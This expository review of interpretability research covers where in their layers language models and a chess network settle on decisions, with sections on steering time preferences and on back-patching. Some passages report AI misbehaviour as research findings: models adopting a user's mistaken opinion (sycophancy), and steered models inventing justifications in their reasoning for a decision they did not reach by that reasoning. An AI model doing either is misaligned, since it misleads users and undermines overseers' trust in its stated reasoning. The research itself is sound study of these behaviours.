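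Sandmann and colleagues describe these rates as lower bounds because the information can take other routes. They conclude that the network "computes the correct tactical solution but does not use it". The tests directly support this for a little under half of those 2,068 puzzles. In the others, the right move may have ranked first because of look-ahead by another route or a general preference for checks and captures.

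Leela also has a second output that estimates its chances of winning. In 97 per cent of forgotten puzzles, this estimate is higher after the right move than after the move the network picks, but getting these estimates requires running the network again on the position after each move. On the puzzle position itself, the estimate averages only 21.6 per cent, compared with 63.0 per cent for solved puzzles. This estimate doesn't reflect the win, even though the right move led in one readout of the intermediate state.

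### A preference for safe moves

Most of the reversals happen inside the last layer, layer 14. After layer 13, the right move ranked first in about 44 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. Layer 14's attention raised that share to 63 per cent, and its feed-forward network then lowered it to zero. The final share is zero by definition, because a puzzle counts as forgotten only if the right move does not rank first at the end.

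In 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent the network plays a quiet move instead. These choices are short-sighted in the sense that the network passes up a line that loses material now but wins more within a few moves. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. To measure it, they used scores from an older version of Stockfish, another chess engine, for properties such as king safety. If $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability of move $m$ after layer $\ell$, and $c$ is the score of a property before the move (in position $s$) or after it (in position $s_m$), then the layer's preference for that property is

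$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\bigl[c(s_m) - c(s)\bigr]$$

For each layer, the measure is the average change in a property if the network chose its move from that layer's probabilities. The late layers shifted towards moves that protect the network's own king and reduce the opponent's threats, and away from moves that create threats.

Next they steered the network at layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On the 10,000 general puzzles, the success rate rose from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, measured on puzzles not used to choose the steering strength. At the best strength, the network solved 519 puzzles it had failed before and failed 129 it had solved. Steering in random directions had a much smaller effect.

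The push was strong, at half the average length of the layer's vectors. With it, the network also solved 34 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved without it, so the push did more than restore correct answers that later layers had overturned. It made the network more aggressive, which helps with puzzles.

Steering at layer 2 recovered 240 forgotten puzzles but hardly changed the readings from the intermediate layers. About three quarters of the right move's gain came in the last layer, as we would expect if steering had mainly weakened the reversal there.

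The network's training goal does not explain the reversals. Leela learns to imitate its own search results, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the right move 93 per cent of the weight on average. The last layer still solves more puzzles overall than layer 13. Choosing moves from layer 13 instead would recover about 3,800 of the forgotten puzzles but lose about 5,500 of the solved ones. A preference for safety probably helps in most games and fails in unusual positions where a sacrifice wins.

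### Tempting answers that lose in the end

Leela often makes the opposite change, from a tempting move to a better one. In one puzzle it solved, an immediate capture was the most probable move for most of the first 11 layers, reaching as high as 87 per cent. The winning bishop check stayed below 2 per cent until layer 6, became the most probable move at layer 12 and ended at 93 per cent.

*Deep and shallow thinking in a single forward pass* (Hu and Franke, 2024) tested language models on cognitive reflection tasks, which are questions with an intuitive but wrong answer. The logit lens favoured the intuitive answer in early layers even when the model finally gave the correct one.

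Hu and colleagues followed this up in the study that included the question about the capital of Illinois. They compared the right answer with one wrong answer in 18 language models. Let $\Delta_\ell$ be the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one after layer $\ell$, $m$ its lowest value in any layer, and $L$ the last layer. If the wrong answer leads at some layer, so that $m$ is negative, their "change of mind" score is

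$$\text{CoM} = \min(0, \Delta_L) - m$$

and otherwise it is zero. Suppose Chicago leads Springfield by 3 at its strongest. If Springfield leads at the end, the score is 3. If Chicago still leads by 1, the score is 2, because the model has moved only part of the way.

A second measure, "time to decision", is the layer from which the right answer stays ahead. The printed formula takes the largest layer that meets this condition, which would always be the last one, but the description and the results fit only the smallest.

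Both scores were generally higher when the wrong answer was tempting, as when a model has to classify a whale as a mammal rather than a fish. The change-of-mind score did not follow this pattern for questions about gender stereotypes or for logical arguments. Mid-sized models had the highest change-of-mind scores, whether or not the wrong answer was tempting, and the largest models settled on an answer earliest. A tuned lens gave similar results in the models that had one.

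These early leads may come from word frequency rather than anything like human intuition. Chicago is a more common word than Springfield, and the first layers tend to favour common words whatever the question. Whichever explanation is right, a researcher who treated the early leading answer as the model's decision would often be wrong about its final answer.

### False examples in the prompt

Language models can also lose a correct answer in their later layers. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task before the real question. In the misleading prompts, every example was mislabeled in a consistent way, so all positive reviews might be labeled "negative". Accuracy in the early layers was similar whether the labels were right or wrong, then diverged at a "critical layer". In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the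 divergence came between layers 13 and 14 for nearly all the datasets.

When its prompt contained false examples, GPT-J answered an average of 37.4 per cent of questions correctly across 14 datasets. When Halawi and colleagues zeroed everything after layer 16, accuracy rose to 47.7 per cent. With true examples, the same cut lowered accuracy only from 65.5 to 64.0 per cent. Such cuts had a much smaller effect in GPT2-XL (from 42.0 to 44.6 per cent), and the change in GPT-NeoX (from 45.2 to 46.1 per cent) was within the margin of error.

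In GPT-J, zeroing only the late attention heads worked almost as well as removing the late layers entirely, while zeroing only the late feed-forward networks hardly helped. But in Leela, the last layer's feed-forward network caused most of the damage. Halawi and colleagues found five heads in GPT-J that attend to the labels of similar earlier examples and copy them. Removing these heads reduced the accuracy gap between true and false examples by 38.9 per cent on average, while removing five random heads barely reduced it.

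If 40 examples all swap the labels, copying the swap is a reasonable guess at what the user wants, so the model may not be making a mistake. The early layers, however, seem to follow the real meaning of the labels. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" with the letters A and B in one dataset, reading the answer from an earlier layer no longer gave better-than-chance accuracy.

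### Agreeing with a mistaken user

*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) looks for the same kind of reversal in sycophancy, where a model adopts a user's mistaken opinion. It tracks the model's preference between the correct answer and the user's answer across the layers. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the preference shifts towards the user's answer at around layer 19. The paper also measures the effect of the user's opinion on the output probabilities read at each layer, which peaks at around layer 23. It interprets the delay as two steps, first a bias in the output and then a deeper change in the model's representations. But layer 19 is where the first change starts and layer 23 is where the second peaks, so the two changes could have begun together.

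The shift at layer 19 in the sycophancy experiment may not overturn an earlier answer. In Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal's multiple-choice tests, the hard decision layer of Llama 3.1 8B was usually layer 18. If the model behaves similarly in the sycophancy experiment, it may adopt the user's answer at about the point where it first forms a clear preference. To call the shift an override, we would need to show that the correct answer had a clear lead before layer 19.

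*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) examines at which layers three open models favor the sycophantic or the unbiased answer, with and without written reasoning. At each layer, it subtracts the sycophantic answer's score from the unbiased answer's score. It reads these scores with tuned lenses, which could show the sycophantic answer at an earlier layer than the model's own output matrix would.

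### Early closure or late override

A short-sighted answer can therefore come from early closure, where the worse option takes the lead early and keeps it, or from late override, where the better option leads first and then loses. The model might also have no clear preference until late and then pick the worse option. Tracking the gap between the two options' scores across layers at the last token can distinguish these cases. The made-up example below shows this gap, the better option's score minus the worse one's, for an 80-layer model that chooses the worse option in every case.

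| Case | Layer 10 | Layer 30 | Layer 50 | Layer 70 | Layer 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early closure | −2 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Late override | 0 | +1 | +3 | +2 | −1 |
| Late first preference | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The better option can lead at a middle layer for reasons unrelated to the question. With 80 noisy readings, it will sometimes lead by chance, and it may also lead because it is a common word or, in chess, a capture. To show a late override, a researcher should therefore check that the lead lasts for several layers and depends on the particular question. The researcher should also find the late components that reverse the lead and show that removing them restores the better option more often than removing random components does. Halawi and colleagues did this with the five attention heads they identified.

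Showing early closure requires the patching test for commitment as well as the readings. A worse option that leads at layer 10 may win only because later layers keep adding to its lead, in which case the model had not yet committed to it at layer 10.

The only relevant evidence from Pan and colleagues' alchemy game is that switching off the 70B model's late empowerment unit made empowerment matter even less, so the unit had been pushing the model towards elements that lead to many others. That is the opposite of an override, though other late components could have been pushing harder the other way.

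## Preferring sooner or later rewards: where the trade-off is settled

In the alchemy game, a short-sighted player ignores what an element could lead to. Economists usually study a simpler case, in which a person chooses between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. The person is told both amounts and both delays, so they don't have to work out what either option leads to.

People tend to value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, which economists call discounting. A common model of human choices is the hyperbolic rule:

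$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

Here $A$ is the amount, $D$ is the delay in days, $V$ is what the delayed amount is worth today, and $k$ is the discount rate. A higher $k$ means less patience. Suppose a person must choose between $50 today and $80 in 60 days. With $k = 0.013$, the $80 is worth $80/1.78$, or about $45, so the person takes the $50. With $k = 0.0025$, it is worth about $70, so the person waits. The two options are equally good at $k = 0.01$.

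Under this rule, a person's preference can also reverse when both payments are delayed equally. If both come 60 days later, the first person values them at about $28 and $31 and now prefers to wait.

### Impatience, poor planning and too little exploration

Someone with a steep discount rate knows that the later payment of $80 is coming but doesn't think it's worth the wait. Someone who plans badly might choose the $80 to pay a bill due in 30 days. Someone who explores too little might never find out about the offer. All three can look short-sighted, but they call for different remedies. Raising the later payment to $200 would persuade the impatient person, but it wouldn't help the bad planner with the bill.

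The Llama models explored poorly in the alchemy game. In Luo and Pan's grid, models moved back and forth instead of going around an obstacle, which is closer to a failure to plan. Neither study measured a discount rate.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, measured discounting and a simple kind of planning, and looked for the layers involved. Most of their work is on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small, open, 36-layer model that answers without writing out its reasoning first.

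### Two measurements of patience

The estimates of the discount rate $k$ come from a questionnaire that the psychologist Kris Kirby developed for people. It has 27 choices between a smaller amount of money today and a larger amount later, and $k$ is estimated as the value that fits the most answers. Kirby's team reported 0.013 for ordinary adults in 1999. The estimate was 0.0025 for Qwen3-4B, which is related to the main model, and 0.0016 for each of Qwen3-8B, a Claude model and a Gemini model.

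Rios-Sialer and colleagues summarise the discount rates as 3 to 8 times lower than the human figure. The factor of 3 comes from Qwen3-4B playing a heroin user, with a rate of 0.0041. In the default role, the rates are 5 to 8 times lower.

In a second method, Rios-Sialer and colleagues varied the later amount in each question until the model's answer switched, then calculated $k$ from the switching point. Qwen3-4B switched on 26 of the 27 questions, with a median $k$ of 0.018, which is higher than the human figure. This model should wait for the $80 according to the questionnaire but take the $50 according to the switching points, so it may not have a single discount rate.

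Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, tested whether a simple instruction could change the preference. They gave 12 models lists of choices, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and asked each model for the number of the question where it would switch to the later option. They used the answers to calculate a discount factor, the share of its value that a reward keeps when it is delayed. The lists could only produce factors between 0.62 and 0.95.

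They then compared each model's average factor when the model was told to be future-oriented with its average when told to be present-oriented. The largest possible difference was 0.33, and only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both reasoning models, came near it. GPT-4o's average shifted in the opposite direction to the instructions.

The 12 models included Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, the two models from the alchemy study. Mazyaki and colleagues describe the Llama results as inconsistent or insensitive to context, and compare the scattered answers of models such as the 8B to a random number generator. The format may explain some of these results, since a model that misreads the list will appear to have an odd preference. Still, the results give little reason to think the Llama models have a stable preference for sooner rewards.

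### A payment that arrives too late

Rios-Sialer and colleagues had the model choose between $20,000 in 6 months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in 10 years. To test planning, they added a deadline to some prompts by telling the model to pick the option with the greatest benefit for a stated time horizon. With a horizon of one, two or five years, only the $20,000 arrives in time. They presented each pair of options in both orders.

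| Time horizon | Payments that arrive in time | Model picks the 10-year payment | Same answer in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | Both | 96% | 92% |
| 6 months | $20,000 only | 0% | 100% |
| 1 year | $20,000 only | 47% | 6% |
| 2 years | $20,000 only | 50% | 0% |
| 5 years | $20,000 only | 53% | 6% |
| 10 years | Both | 100% | 100% |

When the horizon matched one of the payment dates, the model always chose that payment. When the horizon fell between the two dates, the model almost always chose whichever option came first in the prompt. The rates near 50 per cent therefore reflect the order of the options rather than a close choice between the payments. The size of the later payment made almost no difference.

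The mistake is to choose a payment that comes too late, so it isn't impatience. The original Qwen3-4B made the same mistake more often, choosing the 10-year payment 82 per cent of the time when given a two-year horizon. The models that did well evidently treated "time horizon" as a deadline, though the two are arguably not quite the same.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave the test to 30 models. The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 chose the payment that arrived in time in 95 to 100 per cent of cases with horizons of one to five years. A model could get all of these cases right by choosing the payment date closest to the horizon, so the scores don't show that the models checked whether each payment would arrive in time. The Claude models almost never chose the later payment when the horizon was shorter than 10 years, but chose it about 99 per cent of the time at 10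 years.

The order of the options can also create an apparent time preference. With no horizon stated, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the 10-year payment every time when it was listed second, but 23 per cent of the time when it was listed first. Testing only one order would have made the model look either extremely patient or rather impatient.

When no horizon was stated, the main Qwen model, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 all preferred the later payment in at least 88 per cent of cases, so it would be wrong to assume that language models are short-sighted in general. The Llama models' neglect of empowerment therefore needs a more specific explanation.

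### Five searches and one attention layer

To find where Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 makes the trade-off, Rios-Sialer and colleagues used five methods. One was a linear probe. Two others estimated the effect of patching without doing it, which is much cheaper. For each component $i$, such as one layer's attention, they compared its activation $z_i$ on one prompt, $x$, with its activation $z_i'$ on a contrasting prompt, $x'$. They then multiplied the difference by how strongly the output score $L$ responds to that component, averaged over $m$ steps between the two prompts:

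$$s_i \approx (z_i - z_i')\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\left(x' + \tfrac{j}{m}(x - x')\right)}{\partial z_i}$$

They did this once with short questions that offered a near-term and a long-term option, and once with prompts like the $20,000 choice. The fourth method was actual patching on 71 pairs of the investment prompts. The fifth was patching on a different task, in which the model classified goals, such as cooking a warm dinner or becoming a top chef, as short-term or long-term.

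The four methods aimed at preference all pointed to layers 17 to 35, counting from 0. That range covers 19 of the 36 layers, so their agreement is not strong evidence. The fifth method pointed partly to the same range but also to feed-forward networks in layers 8 to 11.

The agreement on the attention part of layer 24 is more informative, because every method except the probe ranked it first or close to first among the attention layers. When the researchers replaced this component's output with its output on the contrasting prompt, the gap between the two options' scores moved on average 56 per cent of the way to its value on that prompt, and no other single component reached 50 per cent.

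But layer 24 may not be specific to time. It also mattered in the task about goals, where the model wasn't choosing between rewards, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues say that the two tasks may share only the step that reads out a decision. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found that the answer letter jumped at layer 25 of 36 in Qwen3-4B on ordinary multiple-choice questions, which is the same layer if they counted from 1. Patching layer 24 on choices unrelated to time would show whether it brings any chosen answer to the last token.

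In their patching experiments, Rios-Sialer and colleagues replaced the whole vector at the last token before the model's choice, one layer at a time. This had little effect below layer 19, but by layer 24 it moved the answer almost all the way to the other option. In nine Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the halfway point of this shift came at 65 to 70 per cent of the depth. As with Olmo's answer letters, these results show only when the choice reaches the last token. They don't suggest that the choice settles in the first layers, although the task and the models differ from those in the alchemy study.

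### Easy to read at layer 26, easier to change at layer 22

The probe distinguished short-term from long-term options using the vector at the end of one option's text, and its accuracy peaked at 99.2 per cent at layer 26. Because the researchers supplied that text, the probe detected what the option was about, not which option the model would choose.

The options in this test contained no time words. For example, "firefighting and troubleshooting" was short-term and "culture-building and capability development" was long-term. The probe was already about 80 per cent accurate at layer 0, so much of the difference between short-term and long-term options was probably in the wording. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested the probe on 60 pairs of options, so its peak accuracy of 99.2 per cent means 119 right out of 120. Accuracy was above 95 per cent from about layer 17 onwards, so the peak is only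 about five answers better than the layers before it.

For steering, they took the difference between the average vectors of long-term and short-term options at layer 26 and added it at layers 19 to 27, one layer at a time. They measured the average log-probability per token of the long-term option's text minus that of the short-term option's. Without steering, this gap was 0.17. At a strength of 20, it rose to 0.68 at layer 22 but only to 0.40 at layer 26. The best result was 1.39, at layer 22 with a strength of 50. That is an increase of 1.22 over no steering, which multiplies the per-token likelihood of the long-term text relative to the short-term text by about 3.4. This doesn't mean the model chose the long-term option 3.4 times as often.

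Steering also changed the model's free-form answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated 13 of them on a scale from −10 (short-term) to +10 (long-term). At a strength of 50, steering at layer 22 shifted the average rating by +2.2 or −4.0, depending on the direction, while steering at layer 26 shifted it by +1.0 or −0.1. At a strength of 60, the answers became incoherent.

As with Gemma's task preferences, the signal may be easiest to read at a layer that comes after other layers have already used it. A vector added at layer 22 is present when layer 24's attention collects information from earlier tokens, while one added at layer 26 comes too late for that and has fewer layers left to act through. Activation vectors are also longer in later layers, so an added vector of the same length is smaller relative to them.

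The best steering range may be wider than layers 19 to 22. Layer 19 was the lowest layer tested, and at a strength of 20 it tied with layer 21 for the best result, so steering at layer 15 might have worked better.

### From a time horizon to a choice, within four tokens

In Qwen's chat format, the prompt continues for four tokens after the user's last word: a marker that ends the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens the next turn, and the word "assistant". Rios-Sialer and colleagues report that the model's choice forms over these four tokens.

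The researchers ran 4,588 investment prompts, with time horizons from one second to five centuries or no horizon at all, and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the vectors varied most. At the first of the four tokens, the vectors were ordered by time horizon, and prompts that led to the sooner option overlapped with those that led to the later one. By the word "assistant", they formed two separate groups, one for each choice. The output of the attention layers changed in the same way over these tokens, so the researchers conclude that attention turns a graded time horizon into a preference for one of the two options.

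If that is right, then at layer 31, for example, the choice would be hard to see at the end of the user's turn but clear three tokens later.

The evidence for this conversion is weaker than it looks in the pictures, because principal component analysis finds the largest differences between vectors, and the choice could be readable from smaller ones. In the same study, this analysis did not separate short-term from long-term options that contained no time words, although the probe distinguished them almost perfectly. A probe trained to predict the choice at the first of the four tokens would be a better test.

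The groups at the word "assistant" also separate in the early layers and stay separate, which doesn't fit the proposed mechanism. Rios-Sialer and colleagues place the conversion in layers 18 to 24, and an early layer can't use results from those layers, even results from earlier tokens. The early separation must therefore reflect something simpler, perhaps the horizon itself, which strongly predicts the choice.

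Patching gives more direct evidence about where in the text the trade-off is settled, though only for one pair of prompts. When the prompt stated a horizon of 8 months, the model chose $20,000 in 6 months. Without a stated horizon, it chose $500,000 in 10 years. Putting vectors from the second prompt into the first disrupted the original choice most at the words that state the horizon. Putting vectors from the first prompt into the second restored that choice most around the start of the reply, where the model writes "I choose:". The model seems to store the horizon where the prompt states it and retrieve it when answering. But the second region is about ten tokens wide, so this result can't show whether the choice settles within the four tokens or just after them.

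### Changing the price of waiting

Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, steered a larger model, the 64-layer Qwen3-32B. (Shenk also worked on the 4B study.) They built the steering direction the same way, from long-term and short-term answers to 400 questions, but made a separate one for each layer.

On 100 new questions of the same kind, the model chose the long-term answer 77 per cent of the time without steering. Strong steering at layer 44 in one direction lowered this to 34 per cent, and steering in the opposite direction raised it to 93 per cent. Steering with random vectors of the same length changed the rate by at most 5.6 percentage points at any layer.

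They then asked the model whether a user should take one sum now or a larger sum after a delay of between an hour and ten years. From the answers, they estimated how many times larger the later sum has to be before the model recommends waiting. Under the hyperbolic rule, this multiple would be $1 + kD$. The table gives the average multiple over all the delays, when the model sampled its answers at random. For the questions without money, the last column shows the largest gap in long-term choices between the two steering directions.

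| Steered layer | Multiple, steered towards short-term | Multiple, no steering | Multiple, steered towards long-term | Gap in long-term choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 24 points |
| 32 | 15.2 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 38 points |
| 40 | 7.8 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 28 points |
| 44 | 10.1 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 59 points |
| 48 | 15.1 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 26 points |

No question about money was used to build the steering direction, so it must capture something broader than the style of the training answers. It may still capture more than time, since Mráz and Shenk note that long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and preventive, and short-term ones more urgent. The strongest pushes were also large, at 36 to 63 per cent of the typical length of the model's vectors on the questions without money.

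The direction also affected planning, although impatience and poor planning are different failures in both people and models. On TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which a model plans a trip of several days, moderate steering towards the long term raised the share of common-sense checks that the plans passed. Steering towards the short term, or very strongly towards the long term, lowered it. Mráz and Shenk don't know which checks changed, so they can't tell whether the model planned further ahead or just wrote more careful itineraries.

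Steering at layer 32 had the largest effect on the questions about money and at layer 44 on the others, so the best layer for changing a time preference depends on the task. The best steering layer came before the most readable layer in the 4B model, but this order doesn't always hold. In Qwen3-32B, the matching probe was most accurate at layer 24 on questions with time words, 20 layers before the best steering layer for those questions.

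The two studies steered different tokens, which may explain the reversal. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added their vector at every token, including the text of the options, and attention in the middle layers carries information from that text to later tokens. Mráz and Shenk added theirs only at the last token of the prompt and at each token of the reply, where late layers can still change the answer. Haim and McNamee found the same split with questions about months, where steering worked at the month's name in early layers and at the last token in late layers.

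## Writing out reasoning: a second chance for late signals, or a decision already made

In most of the experiments so far, the model had to answer immediately. If information about long-term value appears too late in the layers to affect a choice, writing it down before answering might give the model another chance to use it. But in several studies, researchers could predict a model's final answer before it wrote any reasoning, which suggests that the model has sometimes already decided by then.

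### How a late result reaches the early layers

Attention connects tokens only at matching depths. For a single attention head, and leaving out normalisation, what layer $\ell$ adds to token $i$ is

$$a_i^{\ell} = \sum_{p \le i} \alpha_{i,p}^{\ell}\, W_O W_V\, h_p^{\ell-1}$$

Here $p$ runs over the token itself and all earlier ones, $\alpha$ is the attention weight, and the two matrices transform the vector. The last term is the important one because it means layer $\ell$ reads other tokens only as they were after layer $\ell-1$.

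Suppose an 80-layer model is playing the alchemy game, and the vector at the word "city" doesn't contain the information that city leads to many other elements until after layer 72. At the last token of the prompt, only layers 73 to 80 can read this information. The same limit applies at later tokens, so even a thousand tokens later, layer 40 can read only what the vector at "city" contained after layer 39.

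Suppose the model writes "city can make many things". The word "many" enters at the bottom of the stack, so it is available from layer 1 of the next token. The model can then compare city with the other elements using nearly 80 layers instead of eight. Writing also allows longer calculations. Without it, a chain of dependent steps is limited to 80 layers, and each written token can extend the chain by up to 80 more.

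A written token can carry far less information than a layer's output vector, though. In Llama 3.1 70B, the vector after layer 72 has 8,192 numbers, while a token is one choice out of about 128,000, so it carries at most 17 bits. Layers 73 to 80 also have to turn the information into words. The early layers receive what city leads to only if the model writes about it, and if it writes something false, they receive that instead.

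In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) changed the architecture so that lower layers can directly read the higher-layer states of other tokens. On arithmetic tasks, a one-layer transformer with this connection matched an ordinary two-layer one. Adding the connection to four existing language models raised their accuracy on five reasoning datasets. So early layers can benefit from results from later layers, at least when the model has been trained to use them.

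### Questions that need two facts

Factual questions provide the most direct test of whether a result can arrive too late. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) had models complete phrases such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to work out that the performer is John Lennon and then that his spouse is Yoko Ono. They started with 82,020 such questions and removed those a model could answer from only part of the phrase. They then looked at cases where the model got each half right separately but the whole question wrong.

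To find the intermediate answer, they used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a vector into another prompt and has the model describe what it stands for. In Llama 3 70B, the intermediate answer first became readable at the end of the inner phrase ("the performer of Imagine"), on average at layer 27 of 80 when the model answered correctly and at layer 29 when it failed. In Llama 3 8B, the averages were layers 9 and 12 of 32. These delays are small, and in two of the six models the intermediate answer appeared slightly earlier when the model failed.

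*Back-patching* tests the idea by intervention. The researcher records a token's vector after a late layer $\ell_s$, runs the same prompt again, and puts the vector in the same token's place at an earlier layer $\ell_t$:

$$h_{\ell_t} \leftarrow h_{\ell_s}, \qquad \ell_t < \ell_s$$

If the vector moves from layer 50 to layer 20, layers 21 to 50 process it a second time, which gives the model 30 extra layers of computation without any new information from outside the run. Biran and colleagues moved vectors back this way at the end of the inner phrase or at the last token of the prompt.

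| Model | Layers | Failed questions | Corrected, inner phrase | Corrected, last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 351 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 413 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 371 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 595 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 202 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 372 | 63% | 62% |

A question counts as corrected if *any* combination of source and target layer produces the right answer. An 80-layer model has 3,160 such combinations. If each had an independent one in 5,000 chance of producing the right answer by luck, luck alone would correct 47 per cent of the failures. Luck must explain less than that, because neighbouring combinations do nearly the same thing and so aren't independent. There is no comparison to show how much less, such as a count of how often the same search produces a particular *wrong* answer that is about as plausible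 as the right one.

Two results suggest that luck is not the whole explanation. Pythia 6.9B has the highest success rate despite having only 496 combinations. And at the last token of Llama 2 13B, back-patching worked best from upper layers into lower ones, as Biran and colleagues' explanation predicts. They suggest that the early layers store facts that the later ones lack, so a model that identifies John Lennon too late has already passed the layers that store whom he married. They present back-patching as a way to analyse models rather than to improve their answers, and expect written reasoning to improve answers far more.

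### Too late, too weak or outcompeted

Follow-up work mostly confirms that moving late states to earlier layers can help, but not that lateness is always the reason. *CaKE* (2025) also finds that the intermediate answer often reaches the last token late, around layer 21 in a Llama 3 model. Back-patching helped when the model could take the second step from some starting points and not others, which the paper attributes to back-patching strengthening a signal that was too weak. When the model failed from every starting point, copying the state from the inner phrase to the last token usually worked better. Making the signal larger without moving it to another layer would test the weak-signal explanation, since this should help if the signal is too weak but not if it is only too late.

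Yu and colleagues found that the intermediate answer in a two-step question can arrive late and also compete with the final answer. They gave Llama 2 7B phrases such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the right answer is Leopold. In 568 cases involving only people, the model was right 52.3 per cent of the time. In 42.4 per cent it gave the intermediate answer, which in this example is Mozart's mother, Maria. Their analysis suggests that in these failures the last token picks up information about Maria at around layer 28, which leaves only a few layers to get from Maria to Leopold. Those layers do raise Leopold's score, but the same information raises Maria's score more. Yu and colleagues call this partial support for Biran and colleagues' explanation.

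*Auto-Patching* (2025) trains a classifier to decide which hidden states to patch, and reports better results on two-step questions. The results in Serval's *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (2026) are less encouraging. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, correctly answered 96 per cent of questions that required one step of counting days, but only 36 per cent of those that required two. Guessing would give 14 per cent. Back-patching should fix this kind of failure, but when Serval tested it against a control, the effects were small and unstable.

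The order of the steps is also less regular than two-step questions suggest. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used questions with up to four steps that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. With two steps, the intermediate answer appeared first, as expected. With four steps, the final answer became readable in Llama 3 at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate answer became readable at the subject's name, at layer 5.6. The model therefore can't have derived the final answer from that intermediate one.

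Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many facts associated with the words in the question, including the final answer, and that later layers select among them. They compare the early recall to intuition. The layer they report for each piece of information is the first at which it was read successfully, and Patchscopes is noisy in the lowest layers, but the inversion remained after they filtered out doubtful readings. This weakens any argument based on the order in which two signals appear. An answer that is readable at layer 4 may be one of several associations that later layers have yet to choose among. The choice signal at layer 1 of the alchemy model could be something similar.

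### Back-patching long-term value

The same intervention would test the early-commitment explanation for the alchemy game. A researcher would copy the vectors at the element names from around layer 72 of Llama 3.1 70B into an earlier layer, such as layer 20. If the model neglects empowerment only because it computes empowerment too late, its choices should shift towards elements that lead to many others.

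Back-patching supplies only what the model has already computed, unlike printing the values in the prompt. It would work better at the element names than at the last token, because by layer 72 the last token's vector probably also contains the leading choice, and copying it to an earlier layer would give that choice an advantage.

The researcher would have to pick the two layers using some of the games and test them on others, to avoid the problem of the 3,160 combinations. Copying states from a layer where empowerment isn't readable would provide a control. A null result would be harder to interpret, since the early layers may not be able to use a vector in the format of layer 72, although the results for Llama 3 70B show that early layers can sometimes use late-layer vectors when the task involves facts.

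Nobody seems to have published this experiment for any kind of option value. The closest thing is ordinary patching, which moves a state between prompts but keeps it at the same layer. Rios-Sialer and colleagues patched the last token in 160 pairs of prompts about short-term and long-term goals, and recovered less than 10 per cent of the effect at layer 20 and about 80 per cent at layer 27. This doesn't show whether the model would have answered differently if the information had been available sooner.

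### Tool calls that a probe can predict

Written reasoning can give late signals a second chance only if the model hasn't already made its decision when it starts writing. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) examines this timing in two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. Before the first word of reasoning, a linear probe could predict the decision with an AUC above 0.9 on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark.

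The probe's predictions became less accurate about 5 per cent of the way into the reasoning, but were nearly perfect by the end. Its prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases, either the reasoning changed the decision or the first prediction was wrong.

This is early in the text but not in the layers. The probes worked best in the middle and late layers, and the main results come from layer 20 of Qwen3-4B's 36. So the study doesn't support the idea that models choose in the first few layers. But if it is right about the timing, a model that has decided before it writes won't benefit from feeding results from late layers back in.

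Esakkiraja and colleagues then steered the models along the difference between their average state before a tool call and their average state when no call follows. The table shows how often this changed the decision at the highest steering strength, with reasoning switched on. Each figure comes from 100 new examples.

| Model and benchmark | Stopped a tool call | Caused a tool call |
|---|---|---|
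| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The abstract gives the range as 7 to 79 per cent. Steering along an unrelated true-or-false direction never changed a decision, so the effect is specific to this direction. When the decision changed, the model often made up support for the new one in its reasoning. In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool sets the volume. The unsteered model explains that it can't play music, while the steered model reasons its way to setting the volume to 100.

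It's less clear that steering changed a decision made before the reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues took the direction from the state before the first word but kept adding it while the model wrote, so it could have affected the reasoning or the final decision. The change was also very large, since by the paper's formula a strength of 12 adds twelve times the average difference between the two kinds of state.

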